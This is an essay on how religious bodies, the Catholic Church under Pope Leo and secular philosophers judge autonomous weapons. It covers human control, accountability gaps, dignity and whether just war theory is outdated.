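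The appeal's signatories argue that AI is in practice making war more violent and destructive, and that it is too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) adds that AI increases the speed and scale of attacks and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. Better evidence could confirm or refute these claims, but not Pillay's claim about dignity.

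Orthodox churches share in these positions as members of the WCC, but their membership is weak evidence of how any one of them would judge a weapon its own government wanted.

The historic peace churches, chiefly the Quakers, the Mennonites and the Church of the Brethren, traditionally reject all war. Two Christian pacifist groups, the Fellowship of Reconciliation in England and Scotland and the New Zealand Anglican Pacifist Fellowship, endorsed the 2023 statement. Pacifists can support a ban because it would remove one means of killing, but they don't think a human decision makes killing acceptable. Their support therefore adds to the political pressure for a treaty, but it doesn't show that killing by a machine is worse than killing by a soldier.

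### American evangelicals and Southern Baptists

In April 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy agency of the Southern Baptist Convention, released a statement of principles on AI. Christianity Today (2019) reported that about 65 evangelical leaders initially endorsed it, including the Convention's president and several well-known theologians. They signed as individuals, and no church voted on the text.

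The signatories accept the use of AI in war. In the ERLC's summary of Article 10, they affirm that love of neighbour and the principles of just war should govern that use. But they "deny that human agency or moral culpability in war can be delegated to AI." In Article 3 they extend this to every field, denying that people "can or should" cede their moral responsibilities to any AI, present or future.

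Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, and it mistakes a farmer's tractor for an armoured vehicle. Under Article 10, she cannot blame the software, but the article is less clear about whether she was wrong to launch a weapon that would pick its own target. On one reading, culpability always stays with her, so she may use the weapon as long as she accepts the blame and respects just war principles. The words "human agency" allow a stricter reading, on which a person must make the decision to kill. The signatories did not choose between these readings, and they did not ask for a ban.

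Christianity Today's *Google Employees Protest AI Weapons. Christians Might Too* shows how just war principles can support arguments for or against AI weapons. More accurate targeting would prevent accidental killings of innocent people, but the tradition also forbids weapons that nobody can control or contain. The article therefore treats the human role in AI weapons as an open question.

In June 2023, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting adopted an official resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. They declared that humans alone, as moral agents created by God, bear responsibility for developing and using technology. They asked governments and companies to regulate and use it with "the utmost care and discernment", but did not mention war or weapons. In 2026, Southern Baptist leaders promoted another text, the Brentwood Statement, which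 The Baptist Paper (2026) presents as encouragement for local churches. The 2019 article therefore remains the clearest Southern Baptist-sponsored text on AI in war, though the Convention never adopted it.

### Jewish law on agents and on the dignity of enemies

The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, holds that "there is no agent for a transgression". If one man sends another to steal, normally only the thief is liable, because he should have obeyed God rather than the man who sent him.

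This rule would not let a commander blame her weapon, because the Talmud limits it in a discussion of a courtyard that, in law, acquires stolen property for its owner. One rabbi, Ravina, applies the rule only to agents whom the law itself binds, and another, Rav Sama, applies it only to agents who could have refused. A courtyard meets neither condition, so its owner is liable. An autonomous weapon also meets neither, since no commandment binds it and it cannot refuse out of conscience.

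The two tests could give different results for more advanced machines. If engineers built a weapon that could genuinely refuse an order, a commander might try to escape liability under Rav Sama's test. Under Ravina's test, she would still be responsible unless religious law also bound the machine.

This reasoning establishes who is to blame but does not make the weapon unlawful. An objection to the killing itself would need another basis, such as the dignity that Jewish teaching gives even to people who may lawfully be killed. Deuteronomy forbids leaving an executed criminal's body hanging overnight. Rabbi Meir explained the rule with a parable about identical twins, one a king and the other a bandit. When the bandit was hanged, passers-by thought they saw the king hanging. Human beings likewise resemble God, so degrading a criminal's body dishonours God.

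An enemy soldier has at least as strong a claim to dignity as a criminal, so someone who thinks that killing a soldier by algorithm degrades him can find support in Jewish sources. But the parable concerns how people treat a body after a lawful execution, and it does not prove that a human must choose each target in battle. Jewish law also permits, and sometimes requires, killing to defend others. A rabbi who believed that an autonomous weapon would save more lives could cite that duty in favour of using it.

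Six American rabbis were among the twenty people who signed a letter to the armed services committees of Congress on 17 April 2026. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group for AI policy, published the letter, which Catholics, Latter-day Saints and Buddhists also signed. The signers wrote that every great faith tradition regards taking a life as a grave act, and that conscience forbids delegating that decision to a machine.

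The signatories asked Congress to require that, before American forces strike any target AI has recommended, a person examine the choice, confirm that it complies with the law of war and expressly authorise the strike. The law could make allowances for emergencies and for missile defence, where delay is dangerous. They wanted a statute because existing Pentagon policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" and allows waivers, and the Secretary of Defense can change it without Congress.

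The six rabbis signed alongside members of other faiths and did not issue a ruling in Jewish law. In October 2025, Christian and Jewish leaders, including the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, issued a more official-looking statement from Rome declaring that AI must remain under human control. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* presents it as a declaration about AI in general. A declaration that general leaves open how much control a soldier needs over a weapon.

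### Islamic law and the human trust

Classical Islamic law restricts whom Muslims may fight. In the Quran, God permits Muslims to fight those who fight them but forbids them to transgress. The main collections of Muhammad's sayings report that he prohibited killing women and children, and Abu Bakr, the first caliph, is said to have ordered a commander to spare the elderly as well. These rules resemble the modern principle of distinction, and using a weapon that could not distinguish a fighter from a child would break them.

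The classical jurists also considered weapons that nobody could aim at individuals. Most let armies use catapults against a besieged fortress even though the stones might hit non-combatants inside, and they cited a tradition that Muhammad had used one at the siege of Taif. A Muslim defender of autonomous weapons could argue from this precedent that a commander need not choose each victim. An opponent could reply that the jurists allowed catapults out of military necessity, and that an army with piloted drones has no such need.

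Two other Quranic ideas bear more directly on delegation. In one verse, God offers a trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it, and human beings accept it. Commentators commonly interpret the trust as moral responsibility. According to another passage, everyone will see even an atom's weight of the good and evil they have done. These verses give Muslims a reason to deny that a commander can pass responsibility to a machine, since it has not accepted the trust and will not be judged. Like the rabbinic law of agency, they are clearer about who must answer for a death than about whether the weapon is forbidden.

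Raza Shah Khan, the chief executive of the Pakistani organisation that endorsed the 2023 statement, went further. At the 2024 panel, he argued that life is priceless and that autonomous weapons cannot understand its value, according to Soka Gakkai International's *Faith communities reject autonomous weapons systems* (2024). He called on states to negotiate a binding treaty. But he appealed to "humanity" as a norm common to all religions, and he spoke as the head of a peace organisation, not as a jurist.

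### Buddhist campaigning and the lack of a Hindu position

Buddhists commit themselves not to kill living beings, and in an early discourse the Buddha identifies karma, the moral action that shapes a person's future, with intention. An autonomous weapon has no intentions in this sense, but the people who build and launch it do, so they bear the karmic consequences even if they never learn whom it killed. Distance may also make it easier to form an intention to kill, because a commander who pictures only a "target" feels less reluctance than one who has to look at a man.

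SGI, a lay movement that follows the teachings of the 13th-century Japanese monk Nichiren, has made this loss of inner resistance central to its campaign. Its late president, Daisaku Ikeda, warned in 2014 that robotic weapons would go on killing automatically "with no possibility of pangs of conscience or remorse". SGI joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2018.

On 23 July 2026, Soka Gakkai International (SGI) issued its own statement asking states to prohibit all systems designed to select and engage human targets (*SGI Buddhists call for early regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2026). SGI fears that if attacks affecting civilians became partly automatic, conscience would no longer restrain those who fight. It regards that restraint as a foundation of international law.

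SGI also objects that algorithms can repeat and amplify social prejudice. If an army trained a weapon on records in which analysts had treated young men from one ethnic group as likely fighters, the weapon might attack other young men from that group for looking or moving the same way. Better training data might reduce this risk, but it would not answer Ikeda's objection that autonomous weapons feel no remorse.

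Hayley Ramsay-Jones, who represented SGI on the 2024 panel, drew on the Buddhist teaching that all life is interconnected, so that nobody can build true happiness on another's suffering. Taken strictly, that principle counts against all war. It supports a ban on autonomous weapons but gives no reason to treat a soldier with a rifle differently. Christian pacifists face the same difficulty.

SGI speaks only for its own members, and Buddhists elsewhere have often accepted armed defence. The Bahá'í International Community also took part in the 2024 panel, where its representative, Simin Fahandej, asked how faith groups could do more than support treaties and help create an ethical framework. No Hindu organisation endorsed the 2023 statement, and the panel had no Hindu speaker. Hindus may have religious reasons for opposing or supporting the weapons, but these campaigns provide no basis for describing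 a Hindu position.

### Blame, control and a ban

The main positions differ as follows.

| Who is speaking | Is machine killing wrong in itself? | What must human control include? | Do they ask for a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Council of Churches | Yes, it undermines God-given dignity | Power to interrupt, understanding and accountability | Yes, on fully autonomous weapons |
| Signatories of the 2019 evangelical statement | Unclear, but humans keep the blame | Obedience to just war principles, with no set procedure | No |
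| Rabbis and others who wrote to Congress | Yes, the decision must never pass to a machine | A person's approval of each target that AI recommends | No general ban, but a law requiring approval |
| Raza Shah Khan, a Pakistani campaigner | Yes, machines cannot understand the value of life | Not specified | He asks for a binding treaty and endorsed the 2023 ban |
| Soka Gakkai International | Yes, it removes conscience and reduces people to data | "Meaningful human control" | Yes, on weapons that target people |

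All these traditions hold that a machine cannot be blamed for a killing. This agreement is of limited use to campaigners, because a general who wants autonomous weapons can accept it, promise to answer for every strike, and then launch the weapon. To rule this out, a religious body must also claim that someone has to judge each particular killing before it happens. The WCC, SGI and the letter to Congress make that claim. The evangelical signatories left it unsettled, and the classical Jewish and Islamic rules on responsibility do not establish it by themselves.

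The groups that ask for a ban do not always make the strictest demands. One example is the drone that finds an enemy radar by its signal and destroys it, killing the crew. The interfaith group of 2023 would ban the drone if it targeted people or escaped meaningful human control, so a drone aimed at radars could remain in use under strict limits on time and area. Under the proposal in the letter to Congress, no weapon could "complete a lethal act" until a person had approved it. Unless the drone came under one of the letter's exceptions, it would have to request approval and wait for an answer before it struck.

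## The moral case for military autonomy and the dispute over just war

A drone that needs human permission to strike may never do so, because the enemy can jam its radio link or move a targeted radar before permission arrives. Defenders of military autonomy argue that such failures also lead to the deaths of soldiers and civilians the drone was there to protect.

### The duty to protect soldiers and citizens

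The philosopher Bradley Strawser gave this argument its best-known form in "Moral Predators", a 2010 paper on remotely piloted aircraft. He argued that anyone who orders another person to pursue a good goal should not expose that person to lethal risk if a safer method would achieve the goal equally well. An officer who needs a mined road cleared, and has a robot that can do it, should not send a soldier. Likewise, if a drone can carry out a justified strike as well as a crewed aircraft, the state has a duty to use the drone.

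Some people find it dishonourable to kill from complete safety. Strawser replied that drones are only "an extension of a long historical trajectory" of moving soldiers farther from their enemies, as quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014). Archers and gunners also tried to strike from beyond their targets' reach. A government need not give the enemy a fair contest, but it has obligations to its own conscripts and would struggle to justify a conscript's death to his parents if a machine could have done the job.

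Autonomy could extend this protection. People who fly small drones often work near the front, where the enemy can trace their radio signals and shell their positions. An autonomous drone does not need those signals. It also does not need its own pilot, which matters most to a small country under attack from a large one.

Strawser does not go that far. In UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*, he rejects the idea that removing emotion from the decision would be an improvement: "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible." His principle requires the safer method only if it is also just, so someone who believes that killing by machine is unjust can accept the whole duty to protect soldiers and still oppose autonomous weapons. The duty does show, however, that a ban would leave people on the defending side less protected.

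Other philosophers dispute the argument even for piloted drones. Hall describes critics such as Jai Galliott, who think drone warfare violates proportionality, properly understood, and want governments to restrict it. If they are right, making the drones autonomous would not solve the problem.

### Speed, jamming and rivals

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. The crew has 100 seconds to identify it and shoot it down. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew has ten seconds for each. If those ten also fly three times as fast, it has about three seconds for each. A captain who insisted on approving every shot would probably lose the ship.

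Few critics object to autonomous defence against missiles, which have nobody aboard, and the rabbis and others who wrote to Congress would allow for it. The argument from speed becomes controversial when the approaching object might carry people, such as an aircraft that does not answer the radio. A captain defending against it has the same reason to hurry, but a mistake could kill two hundred passengers.

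Jamming is a different problem, and some solutions to it do not require an autonomous weapon. An operator can select a tank on her screen and let the drone finish the attack after the link fails. Because she chose the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, but it would fail the World Council of Churches' test that people must be able to interrupt an attack at any stage. Armies can also steer drones through fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming does not affect.

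The case for autonomy is stronger when nobody can find the target before the weapon loses contact with its operator. An army might need to search for artillery that is shelling a town from far behind enemy lines. If no control cable reaches that far, the army must either send a weapon that selects its own target or find a slower way to stop the guns, and people in the town may die during the delay.

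The argument from deterrence is that autonomous weapons could prevent a war, because governments are less likely to attack if they expect to lose. If these weapons gave one side a decisive advantage in speed or numbers, a country that refused to build them might invite an attack by a rival without such scruples. The leaders who refused would then have kept to their own principles but failed to protect the citizens they were supposed to defend.

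Leo rejects this way of thinking. In paragraph 204 of the encyclical, he argues that deterrence has become more fragile because there are many more armed groups and battlefields now than during the Cold War. He also calls it "erroneous" to believe that security requires nuclear deterrence. To those who say it would be irresponsible not to prepare for war, he replies that the truly irresponsible course is a politics that treats war as inevitable. He wants a "healthy realism" that relies on patient negotiation and "verifiable guarantees" rather than on trust alone.

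His answer is weakest on verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, which an army could change overnight. However, a country can deter a rival without copying every weapon the rival has. Many states have given up biological weapons and rely on other forces to deter an attack with them. The argument for autonomous weapons therefore depends on whether forces under human control could still deter an attack. If they could, a country could refuse to delegate killing to machines without leaving itself defenceless.

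### The American rule on human judgment

Many defenders of military AI accept that a machine cannot bear responsibility and argue that it stays with commanders. The Daily Signal's *Pope Leo, AI, and Just War Theory* (2026) treats "the system selected the target" as an evasion, because the commander and the civilian leader remain responsible. According to the article, Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, contains the same principle.

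The US Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department's summary adds that those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and obey the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The weapons must also have performed reliably under realistic conditions.

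The Pentagon's rule on human judgment does not require a person to approve each target. It covers semi-autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons that an operator supervises, and unsupervised autonomous weapons, categories the Pentagon distinguishes according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. An autonomous weapon picks its own targets, so if one can comply with the rule, a judgment someone makes before or at launch must sometimes meet the "appropriate" level. The Daily Signal calls for humans to "approve lethal targeting", which is stricter than the directive it cites.

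The directive does not define "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association noted after the 2023 revision. An officer therefore can't tell from the phrase whether ten seconds of her attention is enough. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clear up ambiguities in the earlier version. A defender could answer that no single level would suit both a ship's gun over open sea and a drone over a city. That is a good reason to set different rules for different settings, but it does not explain why the Pentagon should set none.

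The directive also leaves out mines and autonomous cyber weapons. Leo's ban on entrusting irreversible decisions to machines makes no exception for either.

Requiring a person to be in charge of every strike would not guarantee good decisions. An analysis from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, disputes the assumption that a human in the system is automatically a failsafe. Armies must also prepare people to work with AI. A commander may be fully responsible for a strike but not know when to doubt her targeting software if she has never seen it make a mistake.

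### Craig Albert's case for responsible military AI

Craig Albert directs graduate programmes in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University in Georgia. He has been a Catholic for more than 20 years and once considered becoming a priest. In July 2026 he wrote that he could not treat an encyclical as "just another op-ed", but could not accept everything *Magnifica Humanitas* seemed to ask of people in his profession.

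He agrees with Leo that people must not entrust lethal decisions to machines, and he would never allow fully autonomous weapons. But he defends AI that helps people find, check and strike targets. He thinks such systems could reduce harm to civilians, though he concedes the evidence is insufficient and the wars in Gaza and Iran make the pope's warnings more credible.

Albert's main argument is that authoritarian governments and armed groups are racing to exploit AI without ethical limits. If democracies hold back, they risk giving the advantage to people who do not honour the image of God in every human being. The vulnerable people Leo wants to protect would then be in more danger. Albert concludes that democracies have a moral duty to prepare to use AI in war, with strict limits.

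His first disagreement with Leo is about war itself. He does not think just war theory is outdated, because the technology that opens new channels for diplomacy also gives aggressors new reasons to attack. He argues that fighting sometimes reduces harm more than absolute pacifism would.

Albert also suspects that Pope Leo would rather pause the development of military AI than govern it tightly. Albert prefers tight governance because he thinks a pause is riskier. He is not sure he has understood the pope correctly, and the Holy See's position paper of November 2026 suggests that their views are closer than he feared. In it, the Holy See seeks to suspend only lethal autonomous weapons and wants the development of AI that protects civilians to continue.

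Albert and Leo differ more clearly on speed. Albert counts a shorter "kill chain" as a possible benefit, while Leo insists that speed must never be the supreme motive for an irreversible decision. But Albert also objects to Pentagon plans, reported in 2026, to speed up operations and let AI initiate some actions while people monitor it.

He proposes much stricter limits than Directive 3000.09. He complains that the directive leaves "appropriate" undefined, that officers under time pressure may approve strikes mechanically, and that AI can introduce an error long before anyone reviews the final target. He wants Congress to require meaningful human control, auditing, testing, legal review and democratic oversight, and to suspend funding for systems that do not comply. He thinks the United States should then require allies to meet these standards if they want to share intelligence, buy weapons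 or operate jointly.

Albert's argument that a rival's advantage justifies AI that recommends targets might also justify autonomous weapons, if they proved faster and more effective, but he rules them out. He therefore accepts that democracies must give up some military advantages for moral reasons, so he cannot rebut a proposed restriction just by pointing out that rivals would ignore it. He would have to show that the particular restriction would require giving up too much.

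### The wording of paragraph 192

Leo writes that the "just war" theory "has all too often been used to justify any kind of war" and "is now outdated". He says it is more important than ever to "reaffirm" this, "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". The statement follows a passage on how propaganda, fear and algorithms that reward conflict make violence seem normal.

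His footnote quotes paragraph 258 of *Fratelli Tutti*, Pope Francis's 2020 encyclical. Francis observes that every war in recent decades has had some ostensible justification. He acknowledges that the Catechism permits military defence under rigorous conditions, but warns that people easily interpret this right too broadly, and that some even use it to justify "preventive" attacks or acts of war that will almost certainly do more harm than they prevent.

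Leo quoted the complaint about misuse but stopped before Francis's strongest words. Francis went on to write that it is now "very difficult" to speak of a possible just war, and added in a note that Augustine's concept is one "we no longer uphold in our own day". Providence's *Contra Pope Leo in Magnifica Humanitas, Just War Theory Is Not Outdated* (2026) cites both remarks as background to Leo's sentence. However, Leo refers readers to the whole paragraph and says that he is reaffirming something.

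### Has Leo abandoned just war theory?

Many readers think Pope Leo has rejected just war theory. *Spurning just war, Pope Leo ends Catholic 'permission slip' for conflicts*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, described him as repudiating a teaching the Church had used since at least the fifth century. Aleteia's *The Pope says just war theory is over* (2026) stressed that his judgement was considered, since Leo's own spirituality is Augustinian and Augustine developed the theory.

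People who share this reading disagree about whether to welcome the change. Marie Dennis, a former leader of the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi, told Reuters that the encyclical exposes "the fiction of a 'just war'". Hunter (2026), in *7 reasons to consider moving on from Just War Theory*, also urges Catholics to take the pope's claim seriously. Providence defends the theory against such criticism. Word on Fire's *'Magnifica Humanitas' and the Just War Theory* describes the change as a step away from almost two millennia of Church history. It says Catholics should receive the encyclical with reverence but may, and even must, express their concerns.

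The critics' main philosophical objection predates the encyclical. According to Commonweal, the Catholic writer George Weigel argued against Francis in 2022 that just war thinking rests on natural moral law, whose truths do not change with politics or technology. New weapons may change what those truths require in practice. The philosopher John Rist raises a more practical worry in National Catholic Register's *From Augustine to Auschwitz*, which is that Leo may underestimate how serious a threat some aggressors pose when he puts his hope in dialogue and diplomacy.

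Other scholars believe that Leo condemned the theory's misuse and kept its principles. Winright (2026), in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*, points out that the Catechism equates the strict conditions for legitimate defence with the traditional elements of just war doctrine. Leo also uses several of these criteria a few paragraphs later: last resort when he criticises autonomous weapons, the protection of non-combatants when he discusses target selection, and proportionality when he laments the decline of humanitarian law. The philosopher Gregory Reichberg makes the same observation. Edward Feser, another Catholic philosopher, quoted in Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?*, argues that Leo rejects only applications of the principles that would permit war for purposes other than strict defence.

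Winright, who teaches moral theology in Ireland, does not think misuse can make a theory outdated. He cites the Jesuit John Courtney Murray, who said the Ten Commandments do not lose their force when people break them. By that reasoning, the Church should teach the criteria more rigorously.

Leo's later comments are consistent with both readings. On 6 June 2026, a journalist on the papal plane asked him about the American and Israeli war against Iran. OPB's *Pope Leo says war with Iran is not a 'just war'* (2026) translates his answer as "There is no just war there." Dawn's *'Criteria for a just war not present' in US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) reports him saying that the criteria are not met, which suggests that he still applies them. But he also said that the theory comes from centuries in which nobody could imagine today's destructive weapons, so his complaint is about the theory's age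 as well as the politicians who abuse it.

The cardinals discussed this when they met in Rome later that month. Cardinal Víctor Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrinal office, told them that the encyclical declares the theory outdated "in practice" and requires a far stricter understanding of legitimate defence, according to National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Closes Consistory With Appeal to Help World*. The cardinals considered speaking of "proportional defense" instead of "just war", according to the National Catholic Reporter. Afterwards Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington said that "basically no war is just", but that military force is sometimes morally legitimate, as quoted in The Boston Pilot's *Cardinals describe candid discussions on war, synodality at Pope Leo's consistory*.

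McElroy's formula fits the text best. Leo keeps the tests for using force, drops the word "just" and narrows the purposes for which states may fight. Much of the dispute is therefore about the name, but not all of it. A country that invades a neighbour to stop its government from massacring a minority is not defending itself. John Paul II taught in 2000 that other states may be obliged to "disarm the aggressor" in such a case if peaceful efforts fail. Leo's phrase "self-defense in the strictest sense" does not settle whether they may still do so, and Catholics could ask him about this case to find out what has changed.

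### Vice President Vance's response

JD Vance, the American vice president and a Catholic, had argued with Leo about just war before the encyclical appeared. On 14 April 2026, he countered the pope's remark that God is never on the side of those who wield the sword by citing a tradition more than a thousand years old (National Catholic Reporter, *Vance questions pope just war theory hours after Leo honored its founder*, 2026). He also advised Leo to be careful when talking about theology. Within two days, the American bishops' doctrine chairman had issued a statement clarifying the Church's teaching (Scanlon, *US bishops' doctrine chair defends Church's just war tradition after Vance comments*, 2026).

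Vance was much friendlier to *Magnifica Humanitas*. On 26 May he called the parts he had read "profound" and said that moral principles never change but their application does, so new technologies require updating just war doctrine (National Catholic Register's *Vice President Vance* (2026)). Two days later he told Air Force Academy graduates that Americans "wage war justly" and that humans, not machines, must make decisions over life and death (National Catholic Register's *Vance, Echoing Pope Leo's Encyclical, Says Decisions About Life and Death* (2026)).

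Vance accepted Leo's rule about machines while rejecting his judgement on a particular war. His position shows that someone can defend just wars, including one the pope condemns, without defending machines that decide to kill. His speech did not change Directive 3000.09, however, and he did not say whether a person must approve each target.

### Whether the ban on machine killing depends on paragraph 192

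The Catholic argument against machine killing starts from the dignity of every person and the need for moral judgement before anyone kills. It does not depend on the claim that just war theory is outdated, and neither premise implies that all wars are wrong. Even on the stronger reading, Leo allows states to defend themselves. A soldier repelling an invasion may therefore kill in some circumstances, but under paragraph 198 she may not leave that decision to a machine.

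Abandoning just war theory completely would weaken parts of Leo's case. His complaint that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible" relies on the principle of last resort, and his demand that weapons distinguish civilians from combatants comes from the same tradition. If he rejected all war, autonomous weapons would be one forbidden means among many, and he would have less reason to single them out.

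The argument also applies to people who accept just wars, but just war theory alone does not require them to accept it. A commander with a just cause might release an autonomous weapon over an area where she has good reason to expect only enemy tanks. She could claim to have met the requirements of distinction and proportionality. Leo needs his further premise that someone must judge each killing to show that she has still done wrong. A just war theorist can accept that premise, as Albert and Vance appear to, or reject it without contradicting the theory.

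Paragraph 192 matters more to the case for autonomous weapons. Strawser's duty to protect soldiers applies only when their mission is justified. If states may fight only in the strictest self-defence, fewer missions are justified and the duty applies less often. A navy could still use it to justify automatic guns that protect a ship from incoming missiles, but a government planning a preventive attack on a rival's missile factories could not invoke it, because it should protect its pilots by calling off the attack.

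## Whether a human being must make the decision to kill

An officer wants to stop enemy armour from reaching a town. She launches a loitering munition that may strike any vehicle matching a stored profile within an area of 10 square kilometres over the next two hours. After forty minutes it strikes a matching vehicle and kills the three people inside. The officer chose the profile, the area and the period, but she never saw the vehicle. Anyone who believes a person must judge each killing has to say whether she judged this one.

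Some real projects are more ambitious than her munition. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) describes one that was then under development for the US Air Force. It would search 33 square miles, more than eight times the area in her example, and choose its own warhead setting. Sparrow and other philosophers have tried to show, without relying on religion, that killing people with such weapons is wrong in principle.

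### Responsibility for a machine's crime

Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has made no targeting error, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court could fairly try when the aircraft makes the decision.

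1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, because an autonomous machine may act in ways that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commanding officer cannot, because the machine chose the target and she did not control its choice.
4. The machine cannot, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and a machine cannot suffer.
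5. So an army may not use autonomous weapons.

Sparrow bases the opening premise on respect. He thinks we owe it even to our enemies that someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. In his view, an army that leaves nobody responsible treats its enemies "like vermin". He compares autonomous machines with child soldiers, who choose whom to shoot but are too young to bear full blame.

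Sparrow's argument does not condemn the officer's munition. He accepts that using existing autonomous weapons is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire is responsible for shells that land off target. He worries about future machines that learn, form their own aims and act unpredictably. In *Robots and respect*, he later acknowledged that the argument probably needs this richer idea of autonomy, and that some weapons then being designed seemed likely to have no agency at all.

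Military law offers a partial answer even for the more advanced machines. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is guilty if she knew or should have known that her troops were about to commit crimes and failed to do what she could to prevent them. The doctrine fits machines badly because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and software cannot commit one. But a prosecutor may not need the doctrine if the officer sent her munition over a busy road, because he could charge her directly with launching an indiscriminate attack. The case is harder if she took every reasonable precaution and the munition still hit a school bus.

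Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, give the most developed reply to Sparrow. They deny that child soldiers leave a gap in responsibility. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, abducted and armed children, and he is responsible for the people they killed. Anyone who gives a dangerous tool to someone not competent to use it is negligent and responsible for the results. By the same reasoning, a machine's poor judgement makes the officer who releases it blameworthy, so Sparrow's third premise is false.

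However, Simpson and Müller concede that some deaths would be nobody's fault. Engineers build a bridge to a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that morality or the law requires. If the heaviest rain in 300 years then destroys the bridge, nobody has done wrong. Similarly, regulators could license a weapon that attacked, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. They argue that this would be permissible only if civilians faced less risk than they would from an all-human army, and if the risk was as low as technology allowed. They compare the civilians to villagers below a new dam. The dam might burst, but the villagers are better off if that is less likely than the floods it prevents.

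Sparrow's later paper gives two answers to this kind of reasoning. The first is that a soldier who carelessly kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. The second is that even if civilians prefer robots to badly trained teenagers with rifles, the army has forced them to choose between two threats it created. The second answer shows that their consent means little, but Simpson and Müller do not rely on actual consent. They need only show that civilians would have reason to accept the lower risk. Their argument is persuasive when the army has a right to fight there, but much less so when it is an invader.

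Their account has the awkward consequence that better machines would kill fewer people by mistake but leave nobody to blame for a larger share of those deaths. If the munition mistook buses for armoured vehicles one time in ten, launching it near a road would be reckless, and it would be clear whom to blame. If it made that mistake once in 100,000 times, relying on it would be reasonable, and nobody would be to blame for the few people it killed by mistake. Sparrow accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible for an accident, but he objects to weapons for which this is typical.

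Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, an arrangement they call "blank check" responsibility. A general who volunteered would have little ground to call this unfair. The dead family's relatives would also know who was responsible, though not why the family was killed. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the premise that machines cannot take responsibility, but a munition that explodes in the attack cannot be punished afterward.

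*Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander 2025) examines the "moral enmeshment" of people who fight in teams with machines. The term fits the officer, who set the munition's limits and is responsible for what it does within them. Sparrow's argument therefore does not show that nobody can answer for an autonomous weapon, but it does give armies a strong reason to decide who will answer for each one before they use it.

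### Dignity and the comparison with shells and mines

Even if the munition made no mistake and the three people in the vehicle were enemy soldiers, the argument from dignity implies that the army may have wronged them. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, brought this argument to governments. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), he argued that machines lack both morality and mortality and should not have power over human life and death. When he presented the report to the UN Human Rights Council, he warned of "mechanical slaughter" and called for a "collective pause", according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013).

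The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, had already proposed a duty not to let machines initiate lethal force unless human beings determine that it is legitimate "in each and every case". Together, their positions support this argument:

1. An army must respect the dignity of everyone it kills, including enemy soldiers.
2. It does so only if a human being judges that killing this person is morally and legally justified.
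3. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, no human being makes that judgement.
4. So an army that kills people with autonomous weapons violates their dignity, even if they are lawful targets.

Heyns's strongest words, that using such machines is an "affront to human dignity", were about law enforcement, as the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) makes clear. The argument is easier to defend there because police may generally kill only someone who poses an imminent threat to life, so an officer has to look at what that person is doing now. In war, soldiers may usually attack someone because he is an enemy soldier, even if he is asleep.

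Critics object that death by shell or mine is no more dignified than death by an autonomous weapon. A gunner who shells a crossroads does not consider each person there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, call the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". Older weapons may even be worse. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* points out that imprecise weapons have often left soldiers to die slowly and in agony. If dignity depends on how a person dies, a precise machine might violate it less.

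The vagueness of "dignity" makes the objection harder to answer. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, counts the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher among those who criticise campaigners for relying on dignity. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, describes it as an open concept that allows even fierce adversaries "to speak with one voice". That helps diplomats, but adversaries who agree on the word may disagree about what it forbids. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* points out that opponents of the weapons have not agreed on any feature that is common to all autonomous weapons, absent from all other weapons, and always offensive to dignity.

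Defenders of the argument can accept the comparison with mines. More than 160 states have renounced anti-personnel mines, and Sparrow thinks the mines show disrespect for human life because nobody decides whom they kill. The comparison with shells is a greater problem, because Sparrow concedes that an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away is unlikely to know who will die, and he does not think this ignorance rules out respect.

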